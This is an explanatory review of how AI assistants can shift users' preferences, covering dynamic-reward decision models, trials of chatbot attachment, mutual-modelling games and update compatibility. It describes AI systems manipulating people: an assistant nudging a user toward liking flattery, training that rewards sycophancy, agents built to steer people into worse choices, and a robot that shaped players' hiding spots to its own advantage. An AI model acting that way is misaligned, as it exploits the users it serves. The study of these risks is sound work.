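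Both assistants could hold accurate beliefs about the user, and each would find that its ordering usually suits the user. An agent therefore can't choose between the orderings just by updating well, because each one produces the preference that makes it look right. Following the user's current preference also affects it, by making it last longer. This user's preference would flip about once every twenty turns if the assistant always put the current favourite on top, compared with about once every eight if the order were random.

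### One outcome, two ratings

Carroll and colleagues model such cases as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP):

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

As before, $S$ is the set of states of the outside world and $A$ is the set of the agent's actions. $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. The transition function $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ now covers both kinds of state, so an action can change the person as well as the world. $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the rating that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give to a step from $s$ to $s'$. Each step therefore has a rating for every cognitive state, whereas in an ordinary decision process it has one reward. Carroll and colleagues assume the agent knows all of these ratings and how the person changes, so the problems below don't come from uncertainty about the person.

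Suppose an assistant has ten turns with a user who rates its plain replies at 0.6 each and would rate flattering replies at 0.2 each. The assistant could spend the first turn on a gushing exchange that gives the user a taste for flattery. The user would rate that exchange at 0 both before and after this change, but would then rate flattering replies at 0.9 each and plain replies at 0.3 each.

| Course of action | Total by the original self's ratings | Total by the changed self's ratings |
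|---|---|---|
| Ten plain replies | 6 | 3 |
| Nudge, then nine flattering replies | 1.8 | 8.1 |

Each self the person could become prefers the agent's course of action that leads to that self. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to all of these possible selves.

Putting the preference into the state, as the earlier examples did, does not solve this problem. Those examples rewarded the assistant for matching whatever the user preferred at the time. That reward favors the user's changed self, because it uses the new preferences to judge everything that happens after the change.

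### What eight objectives recommend

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose ratings they count. The table applies them to the example, with the assumptions that plain replies count as inaction and that the user's tastes would otherwise stay the same.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Nudge | Plain replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each turn | 8.1 | 6 |
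| Final reward | The user's at the end | 8.1 | 6 |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | 1.8 | 6 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had at each turn without the agent | 1.8 | 6 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each turn, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Not allowed | 6 |
| Myopic reward | The user's on the present turn only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self, chosen by the designer | 1.8 or 8.1 | 6 or 3 |
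| ParetoUD | Every possible self must do at least as well as under inaction | Not allowed | Allowed |

If several policies pass the ParetoUD test, the agent picks one that it can't improve for any self without making another worse off.

Under real-time reward, the nudge is worthwhile only if the interaction lasts more than three turns. Over $H$ turns it yields $0.9(H-1)$, compared with $0.6H$ for plain replies, so the two are equal at $H=3$. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for a class of problems with two selves and a one-way change, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon if the changed self's average reward can exceed the best average available without the change.

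Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create others. If the user enjoyed the gushing exchange itself and rated it at 0.7, a myopic assistant would choose it over a plain reply. Clickbait similarly gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later. A longer horizon lets a system take that loss of trust into account, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations.

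Some existing training methods resemble these objectives. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is close to using real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a language model on people's judgements of finished responses is closer to using final reward. A response can then score well by winning the judge over. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why assistants flatter people.

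### Whose ratings should count?

Letting the original self decide keeps the agent from gaining by making the person easier to please. But it can also trap people in their old preferences. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns. Retraining the chatbot later may not help, because it may already have kept him from changing his mind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly objects that freezing preferences may prevent the transformative experiences through which people's values often change.

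This standard also doesn't always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. A defender of the standard could reply that the original self may also have views about how it wants to change. Someone who asks for help learning to enjoy opera is inviting influence, while someone who asks for accurate answers isn't asking to become fond of flattery. The DR-MDP can't express such wishes directly, because its ratings apply to actions and outcomes, not to changes in the person.

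The case for using the later self's values is that people often judge better in retrospect and the later self has to live with the result. However, this gives the agent a reason to change people so that they approve of what it did. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* instead draws on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to use a weighted combination of the values of past, present and expected future selves. In the flattery example, with equal weights, the nudge scores 4.95 and plain replies score 4.5, so the assistant would still nudge. It would choose plain replies only if the original self had more than about 55% of the weight. The combination therefore reduces the conflict between the selves, but someone still has to choose the weights, and the changed self is counted only because the agent might create it.

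A third candidate is the person the user would have become without the agent. This standard allows for the user maturing and gives no weight to tastes that only the agent could have produced. But people left alone don't always change for the better, and if the user would have come to love flattery anyway, the assistant should flatter them under this standard. "Without the agent" is also unclear when the agent is a tutor whose pupil would otherwise have had a different tutor. A designer can choose another comparison, such as a good human teacher, but that choice requires much of the value judgement that the standard was meant to avoid.

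The designer could instead limit influence directly, as the constrained objective and ParetoUD do, but this makes the agent too cautious. Under the constrained objective, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Such a limit could even stop an assistant from telling a user that long replies include worked steps, because Carroll and colleagues count beliefs as part of a person's cognitive state, and the message would change a belief. They suggest modelling beliefs separately and judging outcomes by how the person would rate them with correct beliefs. The agent could then give true information, but it would have to distinguish beliefs from tastes, which is rarely possible from choices alone.

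No objective that uses only the states, ratings and transition probabilities can be right in every case. Carroll and colleagues show this with two mathematically identical examples. In one, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist who is glad to see conspiracy content. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired, and she is then glad to have been nudged. Most people would object to the first and many would welcome the second, but any such objective must treat them alike.

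The difference has to come from something the model leaves out, such as how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* applies this view to people whose moral judgements shift between sessions. An AI system should follow the later answers if they reflect well-formed preferences, but arguably not if people have stopped considering all the information in front of them.

### Showing that the agent caused the change

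An assistant that always puts the long reply on top can't tell from its records whether it changed the user, because the user might have moved towards long replies regardless of the order. Carroll and colleagues define an agent as influencing a person if its policy changes the probabilities of how the person's cognitive state develops at all, compared with a policy of inaction. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the agent, so in practice the comparison has to be between groups.

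Varying the order helps, but not if the assistant chooses it to suit the user. Long replies would then tend to be on top for people who already liked them, and the assistant might mistake that existing preference for one it had caused. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar problem in language model training data. An unrecorded trait such as expertise can affect both which responses people see and which they prefer, so a pattern in their choices may not be an effect of the responses. Random assignment removes this problem.

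The choice of what to randomise also matters. If each user sees a new random order on every turn, all users receive much the same mixture, and the researcher needs a model of how small effects accumulate to estimate the long-run effect. The researcher can measure the accumulated effect directly by putting long replies on top for half the users for several weeks, and short replies on top for the other half. In the opening example, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second would end up preferring long replies. But this comparison gives only the average effect and can't identify which users in the first group would have preferred long replies anyway.

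The researcher should take the final measurement outside the interaction, by showing both groups the two replies in the same neutral layout or asking them the same questions. Otherwise, users who simply open the top reply would seem to have changed their taste. Repeating the measurement some weeks later would show whether the change lasts.

Few studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier five-week study that encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot socially and emotionally for at least ten minutes a day, while another 60 used the internet and AI as they normally would. The paper's literature review also reports that people who spent longer talking to a chatbot tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. If people choose how long they talk, the correlation can't show whether the chatbot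 makes them lonely or lonely people talk to it more.

### What happens over repeated use

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which people discussed relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model remembered earlier conversations in one group, had a profile from a long survey in another, and had no personal information in a third. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one attention check. Drop-out rates were similar across the groups.

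Many attitudes changed by about the same amount whether or not the model had personal information. Feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.19 standard deviations per session, perceived competence by 0.15 and perceived usefulness by 0.12. Participants also became more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues attribute most of these changes to repeated exposure, which is plausible. But every group used AI, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of spending five days thinking about relationships and answering the same questions.

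The trial gives better evidence about personalisation, because the researchers assigned it at random. After the study, people in the survey group were 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people whose model had no personal information. A similar difference for asking friends was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Comfort with asking people for advice fell in the other two groups but not in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model with a large file on its user seems more like a machine and less like a replacement for a friend, but they didn't test this explanation.

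Two other results show why measurement needs care. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the model's advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The memory model had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so the difference may have come from its instructions to personalise. The groups also reported disclosing similar amounts, but the number of personal details in their messages grew faster in the memory group, by 0.08 standard deviations per session. A questionnaire alone would have missed this small difference.

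Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied preferences more directly in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two experiments, participants described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another person. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

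This is a large effect for five minutes, but it compares talking to AI with talking to a human partner, rather than with having no conversation. We can use the subgroup sizes in the analysis to calculate how many people in each group had chosen AI at the start.

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before the chat | Chose AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

Most of the gap therefore seems to come from people who became keener on human partners after talking to one. The changes within each row are only a rough guide because the two questions differed slightly. The first concerned the experience people were about to discuss, and the second concerned a future one. The figures still fit Shi and colleagues' broader claim that the choice is path-dependent, meaning that experience with either kind of partner makes people more likely to choose that kind again.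 They don't show that a short chat with an AI by itself makes people much keener on AI.

Some of this change looks like learning. After talking to an AI, people rated its emotional support 0.91 standard deviations higher than they had expected. Those who had wanted a human now rated the AI's support about as highly as people who had chosen AI had rated it before their conversations. People who talked to a human found their partner 1.02 standard deviations less judgemental than expected. If people made new choices because of what they learned, the conversations changed their beliefs about each partner without changing what they valued in a partner.

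Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people were randomly assigned to talk to ChatGPT about personal, non-personal or open-ended topics for at least five minutes a day. Preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. The longer period makes it less likely that the shift was just a reaction to the latest chat. But because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, it doesn't show how preferences would have changed without it.

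However, attachment doesn't always increase. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* also describes a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, in which people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. Their social attraction to the chatbot and their self-disclosure both fell significantly. Today's chatbots are far more capable, which may explain why closeness rose instead in Akbulut and colleagues' trial.

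Unlike these studies, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared ordinary AI agents with agents designed to manipulate people into a worse choice. After talking to the manipulative agents, people rated the best option lower and the harmful options higher than they had before. This shows that an agent can shift ratings within a single interaction, but not whether the shift lasts or grows with repeated use.

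### Proposals for governing influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should accept that AI systems will shape people's preferences, and should control how the systems do so. They start from the claims that preferences have several layers, from momentary urges to lasting values, that they change over time, and that they form partly through interaction. They support these claims with earlier empirical research from psychology, economics and other fields, and report no new data.

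The formal part extends the DR-MDP. It separates the person's beliefs from their preferences, and the agent's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how a screen presents the options. The agent tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints. It should avoid setting short-term wants against deeper values, act in ways the person will later endorse, limit its influence, avoid making factual errors worse, and keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. All of these have formulas except the last, which is only described in words.

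The later-endorsement constraint would permit the flattery nudge, since the changed self approves of the result. The limit on influence has to stop it. If $\theta_t$ is the person's preference at time $t$, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy, the limit is

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

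where $d$ measures distance, $B$ is a total budget for influence and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap for each turn. The nudge raises the user's rating of flattery from 0.2 to 0.9. This creates a gap of 0.7 that lasts nine turns, so it uses 6.3 of the budget.

Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but $\Delta(t)$ is the whole gap from the baseline at turn $t$, not the amount added since the previous turn. Raising the user's rating by 0.1 a turn for seven turns produces the same gap of 0.7 as the sudden nudge, so any cap that forbids the nudge eventually forbids the gradual change too. The formula also compares only averages. If a policy is equally likely to leave a user's rating of flattery at 0 or at 0.4, the average is still 0.2 and the formula shows no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares all the probabilities.

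Both faults look fixable. It would be harder to settle what Kanwal and Tran openly leave unspecified, including how to measure preferences, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use. That would take a research programme, and without those details no developer could check whether an assistant complies.

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, go further and propose that agents deliberately shape a person's trust, expectations and satisfaction. For example, a robot might slow down to regain someone's trust. They formulate this as a POMDP with separate rewards for the task and for the person's satisfaction. An agent that gave enough weight to satisfaction would choose the flattery nudge. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can improve a person's state of mind can use the same means to worsen it, a danger they call influential inseparability.

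The paper's only new data come from a small study in which students steered a robot competently or incompetently, as instructed. Observers who didn't know the instructions could tell fairly well which it was, with a correlation of 0.69 between instructed and perceived competence. This shows that a robot's behaviour affects what people believe about it, but not that it can change their values.

In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on changes that users don't notice. They define cognitive drift as gradual shifts in beliefs, confidence and standards of evidence, and behavioural drift as the resulting changes in how people decide, check facts and delegate. They conjecture that people ask questions shaped by what they already think, the assistant adapts and tends to agree, and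 the range of questions narrows while people's confidence grows.

This account combines existing research and individual cases with conjectures, but has no equations or new data. It suggests that users protect themselves by deciding beforehand whether the assistant is a tool or an adviser, asking it for the strongest counterargument, treating repeated rephrasing of a question as a signal to stop, and checking important claims independently before acting. These precautions are sensible, but Lopez-Lopez and colleagues don't test whether they work.

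Drift is also hard to detect under their definition, because it is a state that the person would not normally have reached alone. A user who notices that their questions have narrowed can't tell whether the assistant caused this or whether they have settled the matter. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people rated the chatbot as increasingly competent, but their ratings of the appropriateness of its replies did not change. Drift would explain this, but so would people gradually learning what the chatbot could do. A trial could help separate these explanations by tracking both accuracy and confidence in a group that uses an assistant and a group that doesn't.

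## When both sides are modelling each other

Users also adapt to their assistants, and the two adjustments can interfere. Suppose a user and an assistant each save a file to a shared folder every day, named either by date or by project. Either scheme works well, but only if both use it. Neither sees the other's choice until the end of the day, and each then adopts the scheme the other has just used. If they start with different schemes, they both switch every day and never match.

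| Day | User | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date | Project |
| 2 | Project | Date |
| 3 | Date | Project |

They swap every day and never match, although each would have matched from day 2 onwards with a partner who stood still.

A longer memory doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each side instead adopts the scheme the other has used more often. Each starts with an expectation about the other, worth half a day's evidence, and these expectations lead them to choose different schemes on day 1. They still swap schemes every day, forever. After a hundred days, each thinks the other is about equally likely to use either scheme, although both are perfectly predictable.

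Noticing the pattern doesn't always help either. An assistant that expects the user to switch again should keep its own scheme, and this works if the user keeps copying the assistant's. But if the user has noticed the pattern too, both keep their schemes, and the schemes still don't match.

### Breaking the cycle

Suppose the two schemes differ, and the user switches with probability $a$ and the assistant with probability $b$. They match the next day if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

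$$a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

Once they match, copying keeps them together.

| Who switches after a mismatch | Chance of matching the next day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Both, always | 0% | Forever |
| Both, 90% of the time | 18% | 5.6 days |
| Both, 50% of the time | 50% | 2 days |
| One always, the other 10% of the time | 90% | 1.1 days |
| One always, the other never | 100% | 1 day |

The cycle therefore ends quickly if one side adapts more slowly than the other. If the assistant waits for two mismatches before switching, the user has time to match it. But if the user also waits for two mismatches, both switch on the third day and the cycle continues more slowly.

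In the last row, the two sides have agreed on who leads. A user can settle this with an instruction, such as telling the assistant to name files by date from now on. For physical tasks, *The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2022) describes a robot that infers from the force a person exerts whether they want to lead. If the person keeps pushing hard, the robot lets them lead.

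Always following the user can leave both sides with the worse option. Suppose a match on project names scores 1 point a day, a match on dates 0.7 and a mismatch nothing, and the user has started with dates. Over twenty days, an assistant that follows the user scores 14. If it keeps using project names and the user has a 30% chance of switching each day, it scores 17.7 on average. If that chance is only 5%, it averages 7.8. Keeping to project names is better only if the chance is above about 14%, so the assistant needs to estimate how adaptable the user is.

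Zhao and colleagues describe a robot, developed by Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, that makes this kind of estimate and uses it to decide whether to guide its partner towards a better strategy. People were more likely to adapt to this robot than to a baseline robot.

### When forecasts become accurate

Game theorists have studied whether players who model each other eventually predict each other. In the standard setting, the players repeat the same game forever and see every past action. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history. Copying the other player's last action is a strategy, so a player can adapt constantly while following a single strategy. The players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

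In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider players who each know their own payoffs, hold a belief about the others' strategies, update it by Bayes' rule and maximise their expected payoff. If these beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used, the players' forecasts become accurate in the long run and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. It is enough for each belief to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small.

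A small probability is enough because it grows whenever the forecasts are poor. Suppose the user follows a deterministic rule, and the assistant initially gives that rule a probability of 1%. Whenever the user does something the assistant thought at most 50% likely, the probability of the true rule at least doubles, because that rule made the action certain. This can happen at most six times, since a seventh doubling would take the probability above 100%.

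The accurate forecasts cover only the course play actually takes. If the user and the assistant both name files by date from the first day, the assistant may never find out whether the user would have followed a switch to naming them by project.

### The conflict between predicting and optimising

Ensuring that beliefs contain a grain of truth is hard because each player's strategy depends on what that player believes. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) asks whether it would be enough for players to be cautious, meaning that they take a broad range of strategies seriously.

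One such range is every strategy that depends on at most the last five rounds. Nachbar requires the range to be neutral. It must not depend on the payoffs or favour particular players or actions, and it must include trivial variants of its strategies, such as one that swaps "date" and "project" throughout. He then asks for two things:

- Each player's forecasts become accurate whenever both players use strategies in the range.
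- Each player has a best response that is also in the range.

Nachbar proves that no beliefs can satisfy both requirements for both players if neither player has a weakly dominant strategy and both care little enough about the future. A weakly dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. In many games, the result holds however much the players care about the future.

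One of these is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they don't. Suppose the first player follows a rule that depends on the last five rounds and involves no chance. The second player can then win every round with an equally simple rule. If the first player learned to predict that rule, they would abandon their own. Their own rule can therefore be a best response only if they are convinced that the second player won't use the winning one, but a neutral range has to include the winning rule. Randomising doesn't solve the problem, because a random strategy is a best response only if the definite strategies it mixes are best responses too.

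A player who can predict every simple strategy needs a more complicated strategy to exploit those predictions, and the opponent hasn't allowed for one that complicated. Nachbar shows that caution alone doesn't guarantee that prediction succeeds, so players also need some coordination in their beliefs before the game begins. He doesn't claim that prediction must fail, or even that it is likely to.

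### A game that rational players cannot predict

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) prove a stronger result that doesn't depend on the players' initial beliefs or how they update them. In their version of matching pennies, the players win treats instead of money. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other values each outcome.

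For players who care only about the current round, the argument is short:

1. Suppose A is certain to show heads. If B predicts this, B shows tails. If A predicts that, A shows tails instead. No pair of definite choices survives accurate prediction by both players.
2. At least one player must therefore be randomising. A rational player does this only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected value.
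3. If B expects heads from A with probability 0.127, say, B's values for the four outcomes have to satisfy one exact equation. Only finitely many histories could have led up to this round, so there are only finitely many forecasts B could hold and finitely many such equations.
4. If nature draws B's values from a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

So in every round, at least one player is making a bad forecast. The full theorem, whose proof is much longer, also covers players who plan ahead. It starts from a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every Nash equilibrium gives every action some probability. Each payoff is then changed by a small random amount, once, before play begins. The players know the distribution of these amounts but not each other's payoffs, and they base their forecasts only on observed actions.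 If the amounts are small enough, then for almost every set of payoffs, the average squared error of at least one player's forecasts does not go to zero, so that player never learns to predict the other, even on average. Play also does not approach a Nash equilibrium.

An outside observer might still see a regular pattern. Foster and Young note that when players in games like matching pennies respond to the frequencies of past actions, their long-run average behaviour approaches the equilibrium. The players can still keep mispredicting each other's next move, as the two file-namers who counted past choices did.

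### Which assumptions a cooperative pair meets

A person and an assistant who want the same thing depart from these models in several ways.

| Assumption | Cooperative human-AI pair |
|---|---|
| No pair of definite choices suits both sides (Foster and Young) | Usually false. If both name files by date, neither wants to change. |
| Past actions are the only evidence (Foster and Young) | Usually false. The two can tell each other what they plan to do. |
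| Both sides optimise exactly (all three results) | False of people, and at best approximately true of assistants. |
| Each side knows its own payoffs (Kalai and Lehrer) | Often false of a user who is still finding out what they like. |
| Each belief gives the other's true strategy some weight (Kalai and Lehrer) | Uncertain, and harder to meet if a developer may replace the assistant. |

The first row matters most. In matching pennies, an accurate forecast gives the other player a reason to change, but in the file-naming game it gives them a reason to stay. If each side expects the other to use dates, both use dates and both are right. Foster and Young extend their result to any finite game whose payoffs contain normally distributed random amounts, but for those games they show only that failure has a positive probability. The random amounts might make the payoffs resemble matching pennies,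 but the chance of that could be tiny for a pair with closely shared aims.

Nachbar's result is harder to dismiss, because it also covers many coordination games. In the file-naming game, a partner could choose the opposite scheme every day, and a cautious player would need to be able to predict that. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that such a partner would also hurt themselves. He requires only that players can predict the play that good strategies produce. With this weaker requirement, a broad range of strategies is compatible with optimal play in many coordination games, though not in matching pennies.

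For cooperative pairs, Norman's requirement seems more sensible, since an assistant has little reason to prepare for a user who sabotages the shared folder. But Norman shows only that suitable beliefs exist. The two file-namers who count past choices each treat the other as choosing at random with a fixed bias. Neither allows for a partner who alternates, so sharing aims isn't enough for them to coordinate. They need to agree on a scheme or adapt at different speeds.

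### Putting the partner's model into the hidden state

An interactive POMDP handles mutual modelling by adding the user's model of the assistant to the hidden state. The assistant then tracks what the user wants, what the user expects the assistant to do, and how the user will revise that expectation.

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, use a closely related model. Let $s$ be the state of the world and $I$ the partner's internal state, such as their current belief. When the agent takes action $a$ and the partner takes action $a_p$, the agent observes $o$ and the partner observes $o_p$. The probability of the agent's observation and of the next states is then

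$$\sum_{a_p,\,o_p} \pi(a_p \mid I)\; T(s' \mid s, a, a_p)\; O(o, o_p \mid s', a, a_p)\; \beta(I' \mid I, a_p, o_p)$$

The four factors describe, in order, how the partner acts given their internal state, how the world responds, what each side sees, and how the partner's internal state changes as a result. If the agent knows these functions, or has a belief about them, it can solve the problem as an ordinary POMDP.

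The partner may be using the same kind of model. The user's internal state would then include a belief about the assistant, which includes a belief about the user, and so on without end. The usual solution is to stop at a fixed depth. A player at depth 0 doesn't model the other, and a player at any greater depth assumes that the other is one level shallower. In the file-naming game, this gives the following behaviour after a mismatch.

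| Depth | What the player expects the other to do | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No expectation | Keeps their scheme |
| 1 | Keep their scheme | Switches |
| 2 | Switch | Keeps their scheme |
| 3 | Keep their scheme | Switches |

The two players match only if one depth is odd and the other even. Two players at depth 2 fail to match, just as two at depth 1 do, so deeper reasoning by both sides doesn't help here. An assistant with a fixed depth also gives zero probability to a user who reasons as deeply as it does, so its belief can lack a grain of truth, meaning some probability on how the user actually behaves. It would do better to spread its belief over several depths and update on what the user does.

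Computation is another reason to stop after a few levels of modelling. If each side considers ten possible models of the other at every level, three levels produce a thousand combinations. Gori and colleagues describe the general two-agent problem as computationally infeasible. They note that existing methods make it manageable by adding assumptions, such as a known rule for how the person acts.

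Çelikok and colleagues stop the regress by giving each side a fixed model of the other. The machine proposes an action, and the person either allows it or takes a penalty to override it. The simulated person optimistically assumes that the machine will agree with them from the next step onwards, so they override only when the proposed action would lose them more than the penalty.

In one example, a self-driving car is taking someone to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where the passenger will give in to temptation, take over the car and later regret it. If the car predicts this, it can take a detour two steps longer. The passenger allows the detour if saving two steps isn't worth the trouble of overriding. In simulations, the machine inferred such biases from the person's responses and nudged the person towards better decisions when their incentives allowed it.

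No real people took part in the study, and the method depends on the person's optimism. A passenger who worked out why the car kept taking detours might start overriding them. The car would then need a model of how the passenger revises their view of it, which is the problem the fixed model was meant to avoid.

*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) avoids nested beliefs. It adds an "interaction context" to the state, which records who has the initiative, how responsive the person is likely to be, and whether the task is running normally or recovering from a problem. The agent can then plan with standard methods and decide, for example, to ask for confirmation or act alone as the person's attention declines. This suits tasks where the main question is who should lead. It is less useful when the person's next move depends on what they expect the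 agent to do, because the context doesn't record this expectation.

### Learning how the partner responds

Another approach is to give up on reconstructing the partner's reasoning and to estimate only how they respond. Parekh and Losey, in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, assume that a person follows one strategy $z$ within each interaction and changes it between interactions according to a rule $f$:

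$$z^{i+1} = f(z^i, \tau^i)$$

Here $\tau^i$ is the robot's experience of interaction $i$, including its own actions and rewards. In the file-naming game, $z$ would be the user's scheme for the day, and $f$ might be "copy the assistant", "do the opposite" or "ignore it". If the assistant has worked out that the user copies it, it can keep its own naming scheme and wait for the user to match it.

RILI trains neural networks to compress recent experience into estimates of the person's strategy and the rule that changes it. This rule can differ between people and change over time for one person, whereas an earlier system, LILI, assumed that everyone responds in the same way. RILI chooses actions to maximise its reward over many interactions, so it has an incentive to steer people towards strategies that increase that reward.

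In the first of two experiments, 22 people played a virtual game of tag against both systems. On each round the person chose a hiding place on a circle, and the robot tried to reach it without seeing it. Its only clue was a reward that grew as it got closer. Both systems started untrained and continued training from one participant to the next, for 15,000 rounds each. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI. People also hid more often in the half of the circle nearer the robot's starting point, which suggests that RILI had influenced them to its own advantage.

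In the second experiment, 11 people and a robot arm each chose one of five coloured blocks per round, and the robot got a higher reward for choosing the same block as the person. Again, it couldn't see the person's choice. The researchers first trained both systems on 10,000 rounds with simulated people, who copied the robot's last choice, avoided it or ignored it. Each participant then played 30 rounds with each system. RILI matched the person's block more often for 10 of the 11 participants.

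LILI chose the middle block 87% of the time, which was safe because the middle block was never far from the person's choice. This helped with two participants who copied the robot's last choice, because they soon settled on the middle block too, just as the copying user matches an assistant that keeps its scheme. RILI still did better with both of them.

The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest ($p < 0.001$ in both experiments). The test statistics are larger than a comparison of 22 or 11 pairs could produce, so the tests must have treated rounds from the same person as independent. If we count people instead, a result as lopsided as 10 out of 11 would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so the second experiment still provides good evidence. In the game of tag, the two systems each had one continuous training run, and a second might have gone differently.

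Neither experiment tested two cooperative partners who were both revising their models. The tag players were trying to escape, and Parekh and Losey asked the block players to choose a pattern and keep to it. RILI also treats a change in the person's rule as random, not as a response to what the robot has learned about them. This may be adequate when people rarely change their rules, but it wouldn't account for a user who notices that the assistant isn't adapting and decides not to adapt either.

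### When the assistant changes

People also build models of the assistants they use, and an update can make those models wrong. Suppose half of a user's requests are about schedules and half are about budgets. Before the update, the assistant always gets schedules right but gets budgets right only 60% of the time. The user has worked this out, so they check every budget, correct any errors and trust the schedules.

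| Version | Schedules right | Budgets right | Assistant alone | With the user's checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| New version A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| New version B | 100% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

Both new versions are more accurate than the old one. But the final results get worse with version A, because the assistant now makes mistakes in places the user has stopped checking. The user could restore the old standard by checking everything, but that would take twice as many checks.

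In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that an update which made an AI system more accurate could still make a person and the system perform worse together. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Version A scores 90% if its errors are unrelated to the old ones, and version B scores 100% if it keeps every correct budget answer. They also proposed penalising new errors during training, which can trade some accuracy for compatibility. Their systems sorted cases into categories, so each answer was clearly right or wrong. The measure is harder to apply to an assistant that writes, because a new draft can be as good as the old one and still not be what the user expected.

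A user who doesn't know about the update may take a long time to adjust. Suppose they started with no view about the error rate and have since seen 100 correct schedules, so they now estimate it at about 1%. After version A arrives, they would need to check about 82 more schedules, on average, before their estimate reached 5%, half the true rate. In practice it could take longer, because they no longer check schedules and will discover an error only when someone misses a meeting.

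If the developer announces the update, the user can set aside the old record and start again. Checking 29 schedules would then give them a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Knowing which kinds of request had changed would help even more, since the user could check only those.

Users may also care about changes unrelated to accuracy. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored the older model for paying users after many people complained. The complaints show that people had become attached to how the old model behaved. Finding out whether people relied on the new model when they shouldn't have would require comparing their checks and errors before and after the change.

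An update also complicates the assistant's model of the user. Suppose a user who has always picked short replies starts picking long ones the day after an update. Their taste may have changed, but more likely the new short replies leave out something they need. The assistant should record which version produced the replies behind each pick, and give the older picks less weight as evidence about the new replies. It could also offer a short reply in the old style. If the user goes back to picking short replies, the update probably caused the change.

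## How well AI assistants follow changed preferences

Researchers need to know when a user changed to test whether an assistant notices, and ordinary conversations don't record this. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) get around this in *HorizonBench* by simulating the users. They first surveyed real people to decide how often a simulated user should change. The figures here come from the November 2026 revision.

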